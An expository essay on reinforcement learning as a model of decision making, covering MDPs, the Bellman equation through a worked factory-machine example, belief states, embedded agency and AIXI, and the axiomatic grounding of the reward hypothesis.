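# Reinforcement learning as a model of decision making, and what it assumes about rational action

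## What a reinforcement learning problem is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent might be a chess program, a robot or the controller of an oil refinery, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model animals and people. The agent tries an action and receives a reward, which is a number, but no teacher shows it the correct action. Over many tries, it has to find a way of behaving that makes the total reward as large as possible.

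Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's classic textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. Delay matters because an action can change the agent's next situation and, through it, every later reward. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, whereas a reward measures only how good the chosen action was, not whether another would have been better. Sutton and Barto also warn that "reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a family of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and that failing to separate the problem from the methods causes a good deal of confusion. The problem can be stated completely without describing how an agent might learn to solve it.

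### The loop between agent and environment

At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new observation. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Sutton (2022) notes in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* that psychologists describe the same exchange as an organism receiving stimuli and sending responses, and control engineers describe it as a controller sending control signals to a plant. Reward has also been called "payoff", "gain" and "utility", or "cost" when the aim is to minimise it.

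An observation can leave out information the agent needs to choose its move. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in a maze sees a door, but many places in the maze could produce the same image, and each might call for a different move. A state is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what happens next. This is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat it as a restriction on how the state is described, since a description that lacks the property can often be fixed by including more of the past. For example, if a machine becomes more likely to wear out with every run since its last service, "in good order" is not a complete enough description to be a state, but adding the number of runs since service may make it one.

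A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. This function completely describes the environment's behaviour. If the agent's observations do not reveal the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to keep a running summary of what it has seen.

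Take a factory machine that is either Good or Worn. At each step its operator can run it or repair it:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good with probability 0.8, Worn with probability 0.2 |
| Good | Repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −10 | Good |

These four rows define the whole MDP. A Worn machine still earns something, but it never recovers by itself, and a repair costs as much as a Good machine earns in one step.

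The operator follows a policy, a rule π that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. In the policy "run when Good, repair when Worn", every probability is 0 or 1. A policy can also leave the choice to chance, as in "toss a coin when Worn".

The table contains nothing about the operator's memory or how it reasons. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, regard this imbalance as a habit of the whole field, which has a standard mathematical model of an environment (the MDP and its relatives) but no standard model of an agent. Sutton had proposed one in 2022. His agent has a perception component that turns observations into a state, a policy that maps the state to an action, a function that estimates future reward, and a model that predicts the next state. He presents this design as common ground among several disciplines,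 but concedes that it is widely, not universally, accepted. He adds that specific agents rarely have developed versions of all four parts.

### Return and value

The agent's aim is to maximise reward over the long run, which requires a way of adding up a stream of rewards. The return from time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Suppose the operator starts with a Good machine, runs it twice, finds it Worn, repairs it and runs it again. The rewards are 10, 10, −10 and 10. With γ = 0.9 they contribute 10 + 9 − 8.1 + 7.29, or about 18.2, to the return.

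Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that may never end. Some tasks, such as games of chess, come in episodes with a natural end, so their rewards can simply be added up. A factory machine may run indefinitely, and a plain sum of endless positive rewards is infinite under both a good policy and a mediocre one, so the sum can't be used to compare them. If γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed bounds, the sum is finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. An operator with this discount factor would never repair a Worn machine, because repairing it gives an immediate reward of −10 and not repairing it gives 4.

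The environment is random, and the policy may be too, so the agent can't know the return in advance and has to work with its average. The value of a state s under a policy π, written Vπ(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a), often called the Q-value, is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The action a need not be one that π would choose, so the action value is the natural way to check whether a change to the policy would help.

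Reward and value can differ greatly. Haas illustrates this with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee. Repairing the machine is a starker example because it has the lowest reward in Haas's table.

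### The Bellman equation

An expected return looks hard to compute, because it ranges over every possible future. The way round this is to notice that the return contains a copy of itself. Take γ out of every term after the first and what remains in the bracket is the return from the next step:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Now average both sides, given that the agent is in state s and follows π. The left side becomes Vπ(s) by definition. On the right, the average of the next reward comes straight from the policy and the function p. That leaves the average of Gₜ₊₁. Here the Markov property does its work: once the agent has reached s′, how it got there makes no difference to what follows, so the expected return from that point is simply Vπ(s′). The result is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

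Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γVπ(s′))

The inner sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. In words, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so for the machine there are two equations in two unknowns, which are easy to solve by hand.

Consider first the policy of running the machine when Good and repairing it when Worn, with γ = 0.9:

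V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × V(Worn))

V(Worn) = −10 + 0.9 × V(Good)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(Good) = 8.2 + 0.882 × V(Good), so V(Good) = 8.2 / 0.118, or about 69.5. V(Worn) is then about 52.5.

If the operator never repairs, a Worn machine earns 4 at every step for ever:

V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 × V(Worn)

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × V(Worn))

The values are 40 for Worn and 17.2 / 0.28, or about 61.4, for Good. The repairing policy is worth more from either state, by about 8 from Good and 12.5 from Worn.

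Repairing beats never repairing, but comparing these two policies does not show that either is the best of all those available. We can use action values to check whether changing a single action would improve a policy. If an operator who never repairs made one repair and then went back to never repairing, that repair would have an action value of −10 + 0.9 × 61.4, about 45.3. This is more than the 40 from never repairing, so even one repair would be an improvement. Under the repairing policy, running a Worn machine once more before repairing it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 52.5, about 51.3, slightly less than the 52.5 from repairing at once. The gap is small because the operator delays the repair by only one step. Repairing a Good machine is worth about 62.5, against 69.5 for running it, so no single change improves on the repairing policy in either state.

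That is enough to prove it optimal. The values of an optimal policy satisfy a second version of the equation, the Bellman optimality equation, in which the agent takes the best action instead of averaging over what its policy happens to do:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γV*(s′))

In an MDP with finitely many states, actions and rewards, and γ below 1, this has exactly one solution, and at least one policy achieves it from every state at once. Whether to repair a Worn machine depends on the figures in the table. If a repair cost more than about 15.3, an operator would do better to leave the machine Worn.

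An agent that knows V* needs to look only one step ahead. It can choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, because V* already accounts for all later rewards. If it knows the optimal action values, it can choose the action with the largest value without looking ahead.

Few real problems can be solved exactly. Sutton and Barto's chapter lists three conditions for an exact solution: the agent knows the function p accurately, it has enough computing power, and the states have the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and last of these, but it has about 10²⁰ positions, and the chapter estimates that solving the equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of its day. Reinforcement learning methods are largely ways to approximate the solution when the agent's designers cannot write down p or the calculation would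 take too much computing power. They often do this using the transitions the agent has experienced.

### Expected utility and the uses of a decision model

The standard of choosing the option with the highest average return comes from expected utility theory, which Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces to Blaise Pascal's work on gambling. Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, $4 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each term adds 50 cents to the average, so by Pascal's rule the gamble is worth any finite price, but hardly anybody would pay much for it. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should instead average the satisfaction, or utility, of their total wealth, which he assumed grows with the logarithm of that wealth. On that rule the gamble is worth only $2 to someone who owns nothing else. The modern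 theory lets each chooser have their own utility function u. An option that leads to outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has expected utility Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), and the chooser should take the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, chooses as if maximising the expectation of some such function. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to people who must supply their own probabilities. As Murphy notes, choosing a policy for its expected sum of rewards applies the same principle, with the return in place of utility.

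People use this kind of decision model for different purposes. Used normatively, it sets a standard for how one should choose. For example, given these costs and this discount factor, the operator ought to repair the machine. Used descriptively, it is a hypothesis about how agents do choose, which an observer could test by watching whether real operators repair their machines. An engineer uses it constructively, to build a controller that keeps the machine profitable. Buchak discusses the normative and descriptive uses, along with an interpretive one in which philosophers infer a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences. Sutton and Barto explicitly take the constructive approach. They explore idealised learning situations from the standpoint of an artificial intelligence researcher or engineer, and do not theorise directly about how people or animals learn.

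The same evidence can count differently for each use. Most people would take a sure $100 over an even chance of $50 or $150. A model that predicts indifference describes them wrongly. Whether it also fails as a norm depends on whether those people are unreasonable, and Buchak observes that they do not seem to be. An engineer may care about neither question, as long as the controller works. The uses also differ in where the goal comes from. A normative theorist usually takes the chooser's preferences as given and asks what follows from them, while an engineer writes the reward and so decides what the agent will try to do.

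In practice, the normative and descriptive uses of reinforcement learning overlap. Haas describes reinforcement learning methods as roughly normative, since they characterise optimal ways of learning from an environment, but adds that they also predict and explain a wide range of findings in neuroscience, psychology, psychiatry and economics. That success does not by itself show that the behaviour is rational, because a model can accurately describe a creature that chooses badly.

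### Where the framework came from

The mixture of uses has a historical explanation. Sutton and Barto trace the field to two lines of work that stayed separate for decades. One began in the psychology of animal learning. In 1911 Edward Thorndike formulated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response closely followed by satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one closely followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine on similar lines, with a "pleasure-pain system" that made tentative choices permanent or cancelled them. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a learner for noughts and crosses out of matchboxes, one for each position, filled with beads whose colours stood for moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for that position, then after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the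 result.

The other line came from engineering. In the 1950s control theorists wanted controllers that would maximise or minimise some measure of a system's behaviour over time. Bellman developed dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve such problems using what is now called the Bellman equation. In 1957 he introduced the MDP, the version of the problem with discrete steps and chance. This work involved little learning, since the usual methods assumed complete knowledge of the system. In their simplest form they also compute backwards from the end, whereas learning has to proceed forwards in time. Sutton and Barto suspect that these differences, together with the distance between the disciplines, kept the two lines apart for so long.

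Sutton and Barto did much to bring them together. Around 1980, starting from theories of animal learning, they developed methods in which an agent uses a later prediction of reward to correct an earlier one. In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they applied such a method to balancing a pole on a moving cart. Sutton and Barto credit the full union with dynamic programming to Chris Watkins, who introduced Q-learning in 1989. The pair later received the A.M. Turing Award, which *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from the Alberta institute Amii, likens to a Nobel Prize for computer science. The field kept vocabulary from psychology, but Kaelbling, Littman and Moore caution in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* that computer scientists use the word "reinforcement" quite differently from psychologists.

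### The choices a modeller makes

The machine arrived with its states, rewards and discount factor already filled in. In any real application someone has to supply them, and Abel and colleagues argue that researchers often settle such matters by convention, without noticing that they have assumed anything. A modeller has to decide:

1. Where the agent ends and the environment begins. The gauge that reports wear could fall on either side of the line, and so could the device that records the earnings.
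2. What the reward is. The figures 10, 4 and −10 leave out noise and injuries unless someone puts a price on them, and the assumption that every goal can take the form of such a number, the reward hypothesis, is open to dispute.
3. How to weigh delay and risk. A γ of 0.9 is a judgement about the future, and an average treats steady earnings and wildly variable ones alike if their means are equal.
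4. How the agent revises its policy in the light of experience, when nobody has told it that a Good machine stays Good with probability 0.8.
5. How much to explore. An operator who has never tried a repair has no evidence of what a repair does, and each trial on a Worn machine costs 10.
6. Which environments the learner treats as possible, and what counts as success if the true one is not among them. A model with two conditions has no room for a machine that breaks beyond repair.
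7. Whether the environment reacts to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. An insurer who predicts whether the operator will repair, and sets the premium accordingly, makes the payoff depend on that prediction, and the function p(s′, r | s, a) has no place for one.

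## Drawing the line between agent and environment

An operator's decision to repair the machine passes through a hand, a switch and a motor before it affects the machine, and the line between agent and environment could fall at any of these points. Sutton and Barto's rule, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. This usually puts the line well inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors are part of its environment, as are a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. For example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

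The rule allows the line to be drawn in more than one place. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, torques on the tyres or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto set this case as an exercise, and ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level. They think the line can fall in different places for different purposes. A single robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of another's state. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the line can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

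Where the line is drawn affects what counts as optimal. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that learn to play Atari games. These programs usually shrink the screen image before processing it, and this step could belong to the agent or to the environment. The program behaves identically either way, and any fixed policy keeps the same value. But the optimal action values can differ, because an agent that receives the full image could use details that shrinking removes. Many proofs that a learning method finds a nearly optimal policy assume that the learner can represent the optimal action values. Jiang points out that whether this assumption holds can depend on where the line is drawn.

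In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices like this one. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection matters to a biologist asking whether a cell is an agent, but an engineer who has already decided what to control can accept that the line is partly conventional.

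### Where the reward is

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent even when the agent's own body computes it. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. For example, an operator who could write any figure in the earnings record would have no reason to look after the machine.

Biology seems to count against this placement. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that the environment does not evaluate anything for an animal, not even food or water. Evolution has presumably given animals internal mechanisms that do the evaluating. In a model by Keramati and Gutkin, the body has an ideal level for each of several physiological variables. Reward is positive when a change brings the body closer to these levels and negative when a change moves it away. Water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal, but not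 to one that has drunk enough.

The usual reply is to divide the environment in two, an idea that *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes from work by Singh and others in 2004. The external environment supplies stimuli, such as a parent's praise. The internal environment is in the same organism as the agent and turns those stimuli into reward. The mathematics still applies, because the part that chooses actions still cannot choose its reward. However, "agent" no longer means the whole animal. The state also has to include facts about the body, because nobody could predict how rewarding the next drink will be without knowing how thirsty the animal is.

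### What the state must record

As an equation, the Markov property is

P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ)

An agent that cannot observe such a state has to act on a state it infers from its history of interaction. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this inferred state the agent state.

Suppose the operator cannot see whether the machine is Good or Worn and has only a gauge. The gauge reads "worn" with probability 0.8 if the machine is Worn and 0.3 if it is Good. The operator learns the earnings only at the end of the year, since a payment of 4 would reveal that the machine is Worn.

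The gauge reading does not have the Markov property. Just after a repair the machine is certainly Good, so a reading of "worn" is a false alarm. After ten runs without a repair, the same reading is correct with probability about 0.96. The Bellman equation gives each state one value, but the expected return after a reading depends on what came before it. A policy based only on the latest reading must also treat the two cases alike.

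The cost can be large. The table gives the expected return for several ways of operating the machine, starting from Good with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| See the true condition and repair when Worn | 69.5 |
| Make the best use of all past readings and repairs | just under 66 |
| Repair after two "worn" readings in a row | 64.7 |
| Never repair | 61.4 |
| Repair after every "worn" reading | 51.1 |

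An operator who acts on every reading does worse than one who ignores the gauge, because three in ten readings on a Good machine lead to a needless repair. Remembering one earlier reading recovers most of the loss.

### Belief states

To make the best use of the past, the operator can keep track of the probability that the machine is Worn. Suppose this probability starts at 0.5 and the gauge reads "worn". A Worn machine would produce that reading with probability 0.8 and a Good one with probability 0.3, so by Bayes' rule the new probability is

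(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the operator now runs the machine, it may wear out, which raises the probability that it is worn to 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.78. A second "worn" reading would raise it to 0.91, and a "good" reading would lower it to 0.51. A repair would reset it to 0, whatever the gauge read next.

The probabilities an agent assigns to the hidden states are its belief state, written b. In general, after action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

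b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula uses the past only through the old belief b. Two operators with different histories but the same belief therefore face the same probabilities for everything that follows, and this restores the Markov property. The expected reward also depends only on the belief: if b is the probability of Worn, running the machine earns 10 − 6b on average and repairing it earns −10b. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, thus becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. In this example the best policy is to repair once b passes about 0.8, so at 0.73 the operator should run the machine again.

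This solution requires the agent to know the transition probabilities and the reliability of the gauge, and an error in either will distort every later belief. The number of hidden states can also grow quickly. Twenty machines that affect one another's wear have 2²⁰ joint conditions, more than a million, and a general belief needs a probability for each. Planning is harder still, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. For some goals with no time limit, such as returning to a target again and again with at least a given probability, no algorithm can always tell whether a suitable policy exists. Practical systems often approximate the belief, or replace it with a compressed record of recent observations and actions.

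### Environments as functions of histories

A more general approach does not use states. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines an environment as any function that takes a history and the next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy is any function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. Together they determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the expected return. In one example, a bird chooses between levers that may release seeds. A lever could release seeds with certainty if it was not the last one the bird used, and with probability 0.5 if it was. The definition covers this case without requiring anyone to identify a state.

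*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that these definitions are symmetrical. If actions and observations swap places, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. Only the reward, or some other statement of whose goal is being considered, identifies which side is the decision maker.

A full history always has the Markov property, since it leaves nothing out. But no history occurs twice in one continuing run, so the agent can never try another action in exactly the same situation. With two actions and two gauge readings, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 steps. To learn anything, the agent has to assume that some histories resemble others, and modeling the problem as an MDP is one way to do that.

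### An agent inside its own world

Every formulation so far separates the agent from its environment and lets only observations and actions pass between them, but a real controller is a physical object that can overheat or lose power. *Agency in Physics* (2020) describes the agent as the system whose physical links we leave out of our description. Sutton and Barto's rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment has a similar result if we apply it strictly. No computer can change its own circuits arbitrarily, so even the hardware that makes the decision would fall outside the agent.

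*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent separate from its environment, with Emmy, an agent that is part of its environment. It models Alexei mathematically as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every environment a program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a world containing AIXI may therefore not be among the environments AIXI considers, in which case theorems that assume the world is among them no longer apply. Losing the guarantee these theorems provide does not prove that AIXI would act badly.

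Critics have often predicted that a machine approximating AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer, because it gives no probability to being part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to replace such claims with proofs. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only what it will perceive. They studied a variant, joint AIXI, which treats actions and perceptions as a single sequence that one program might have produced. Its hypotheses therefore gain or lose weight according to how well they predict both.

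In the very simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number.

However, an adversary has to choose those actions, and no program could generate them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so it remains open whether it would learn to behave well in practice. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, with the remainder covering the chance that the sequence stops. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually predicts every deterministic environment in its class correctly, even when an adversary chooses the actions.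 Whether this holds for environments that involve chance is an open question, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

These theorems concern one consequence of being part of the world, namely that the agent's actions come from a process its own hypotheses cannot describe. They do not model a computer that can break, so they neither confirm nor refute the anvil story. A more ambitious repair gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The agent can then reason about itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

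### When a sharp boundary is good enough

Wyeth defends treating the agent as separate from its environment in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. People believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from the physical world, and they managed well enough, perhaps because they evolved to feel pain, which protected them from the consequences. A small modification of AIXI might protect it in a similar way. AIXI could also learn from experience that its motors sometimes fail to carry out its choices, since that is a fact about the environment. Wyeth first said the essay rebutted nearly all criticisms, but later called this a drastic overstatement and accepted that many of them are roughly correct, though not formal enough.

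The comparison with people gives only partial support. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves severely, so other people stay safe because they feel pain, not because of their theory of the mind. An engineer who relies on the same solution has to anticipate the dangers and attach a negative reward to their early signs.

Two results from 2025 give more exact conditions. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, such as a group of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to their neighbours. The paper proves that if only the agent's designated inputs can affect its internal state, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. In that case the sharp boundary is exact even though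 the agent is physically part of its world. A controller in a sealed cabinet with its own power supply nearly meets this condition, but one that shares a circuit with the machine does not, because a surge from a Worn machine could alter its memory without passing through the gauge.

The other condition is that the agent treats its own policy and its environment as independent, so that learning about one gives it no information about the other. Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent uncertain about both then has the same best policy as an ordinary agent outside the world. A sealed cabinet does not guarantee this independence. If a second factory runs a copy of the same controller and the two factories compete for customers, each controller's choice is evidence of what the other will do.

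## Stating a goal as a reward

The machine's owner wanted money, which is already measured in numbers, but most goals are not. For example, an owner who wants a learning agent to keep the machine running without anyone getting hurt must find rewards whose expected sum is largest when the agent does what the owner meant.

Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, is that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. Abel and colleagues call it one of the three dogmas of the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why it matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

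### Reward and intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, suggests more boldly that intelligence itself arises from maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

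This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express, not the abilities an agent develops while pursuing one. A squirrel could become clever by avoiding hunger even if no reward could express the goal of treating others fairly. But Silver and colleagues also wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that weighted combinations miss some good options.

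Suppose a factory has three production plans. One scores 10 for output and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for output and 10 for safety, and a balanced plan scores 4 for each. If a plan's total is a weighted sum, with weight w on output and 1 − w on safety, the better of the two lopsided plans always totals at least 5, while the balanced plan totals 4. No choice of weights makes the balanced plan score highest, though many owners would choose it.

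The example does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward need not be a weighted sum. If the factory chooses only once, the owner can give the balanced plan the largest reward. The owner faces the difficulty again when output and safety build up over many steps and the balance between the final totals matters, because the reward for one step cannot depend on totals that the state does not record.

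Vamplew and colleagues add that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods that handle several rewards are more general. An agent that learns about output and safety separately can also adjust quickly if the owner's priorities change. That is a good reason to keep the scores separate during learning, but stating a goal also requires a rule for ranking the options. Without one, an agent can't choose between scores of 10 and 0 and scores of 4 and 4, and the rule may turn out to be equivalent to giving each option a single score.

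Their argument from biology has a similar gap. They argue that no single signal could combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) also criticize scalar reward, but they concede that having many drives is not enough to rule it out. The state can record how urgent each drive is, just as it recorded the animal's thirst.

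### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a reward can express. They take a goal to be a set of preferences over finite histories, and over lotteries that give each history some probability. Write A ≿ B if A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B if the two are equally good. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to B. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

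1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. An owner who compares a productive year with one injury to a lean year with none must prefer one of them or be indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an option.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. An owner who prefers a new machine to a repaired one, and a repaired one to a worn one, must prefer the new machine to the worn one.
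3. Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1 (excluding 0 and 1 themselves). Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Let A be full output, B half output and C a fire. Some chance of fire must be small enough that the owner would accept it in return for full output. An owner who would accept no chance of fire, however tiny, violates this axiom.

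By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these are exactly the preferences that rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u, which here is defined on histories. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit.

These axioms compare whole histories and place no conditions on how the value of a history depends on its steps. An owner can still turn u into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about:

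r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest transition (one observation and one action), and h·t is h followed by t. When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. The four axioms are therefore enough to make the reward hypothesis true if rewards can depend on the whole history.

But such a reward may depend on the entire history. Suppose the owner wants one inspection a year, so the first is worth 5 and a second is worth −3. The reward for an inspection then depends on whether there has already been one that year. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and the four axioms do not guarantee that a suitable one exists.

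### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

To find the missing condition, suppose that a Markov reward and a discount factor do represent the preferences. Putting the same transition t in front of two lotteries A and B then adds the same reward to both and multiplies the difference between them by the discount factor:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

The discount factor γ(t) may vary with the transition. This equation compares the sizes of utilities, but an axiom about preferences can mention only which lotteries are better. To get rid of the subtraction, move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t). With q = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the result is

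q u(t·A) + (1 − q) u(B) = q u(t·B) + (1 − q) u(A)

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation amounts to indifference:

q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A

Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. It is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1 and q is therefore ½. A coin toss will give an employee either a pleasant week or an unpleasant one, and one of the two weeks starts with a dull meeting. The axiom requires the employee not to care which week has the meeting, since the chance of attending it is one half either way. If γ(t) is 0.9, the meeting also reduces the value of the week after it, and q rises to about 0.53 to compensate. For example, if the weeks are worth 10 and 0 and the meeting −1, both lotteries are worth about 4.2.

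The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u that ranks lotteries by their expected utility, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that, for every transition t and history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with the utility of the empty history set to 0. The proof is short. The first four axioms supply u. In the equation with q, let A be the history h and let B be the empty history, then multiply by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and defining r(t) as u(t) completes the step. In the other direction, if the formula holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is. It therefore takes the same value for any two histories, which is the fifth axiom rearranged.

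Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

If the discount factor γ is constant and below 1, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is always 1, it is a plain sum of rewards. A γ of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preferences determine γ. For example, someone who values two identical steps in a row at 1.9 times as much as one has a γ of 0.9 for that step.

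Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a formula of the same form from an axiom that is easier to understand. Under their memorylessness axiom, A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B, so what has already happened never changes how someone ranks what could come next. The axiom allows the multiplier to exceed 1, which would make later rewards count for more than earlier ones. A diner who usually prefers curry to soup, but not after having curry for lunch, violates both memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference.

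### When the goal belongs to a designer

In most applications the preferences belong to a designer, and the agent only receives the rewards. The theorem still holds if the histories consist of what the designer observes. A factory owner may see the accounts, the injury reports and the operator's actions, while the operator sees only a gauge. The owner's preferences must then satisfy the axioms over histories of what the owner sees. Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by the discount factors of all earlier steps before sending it, so the agent only has to add up what it receives.

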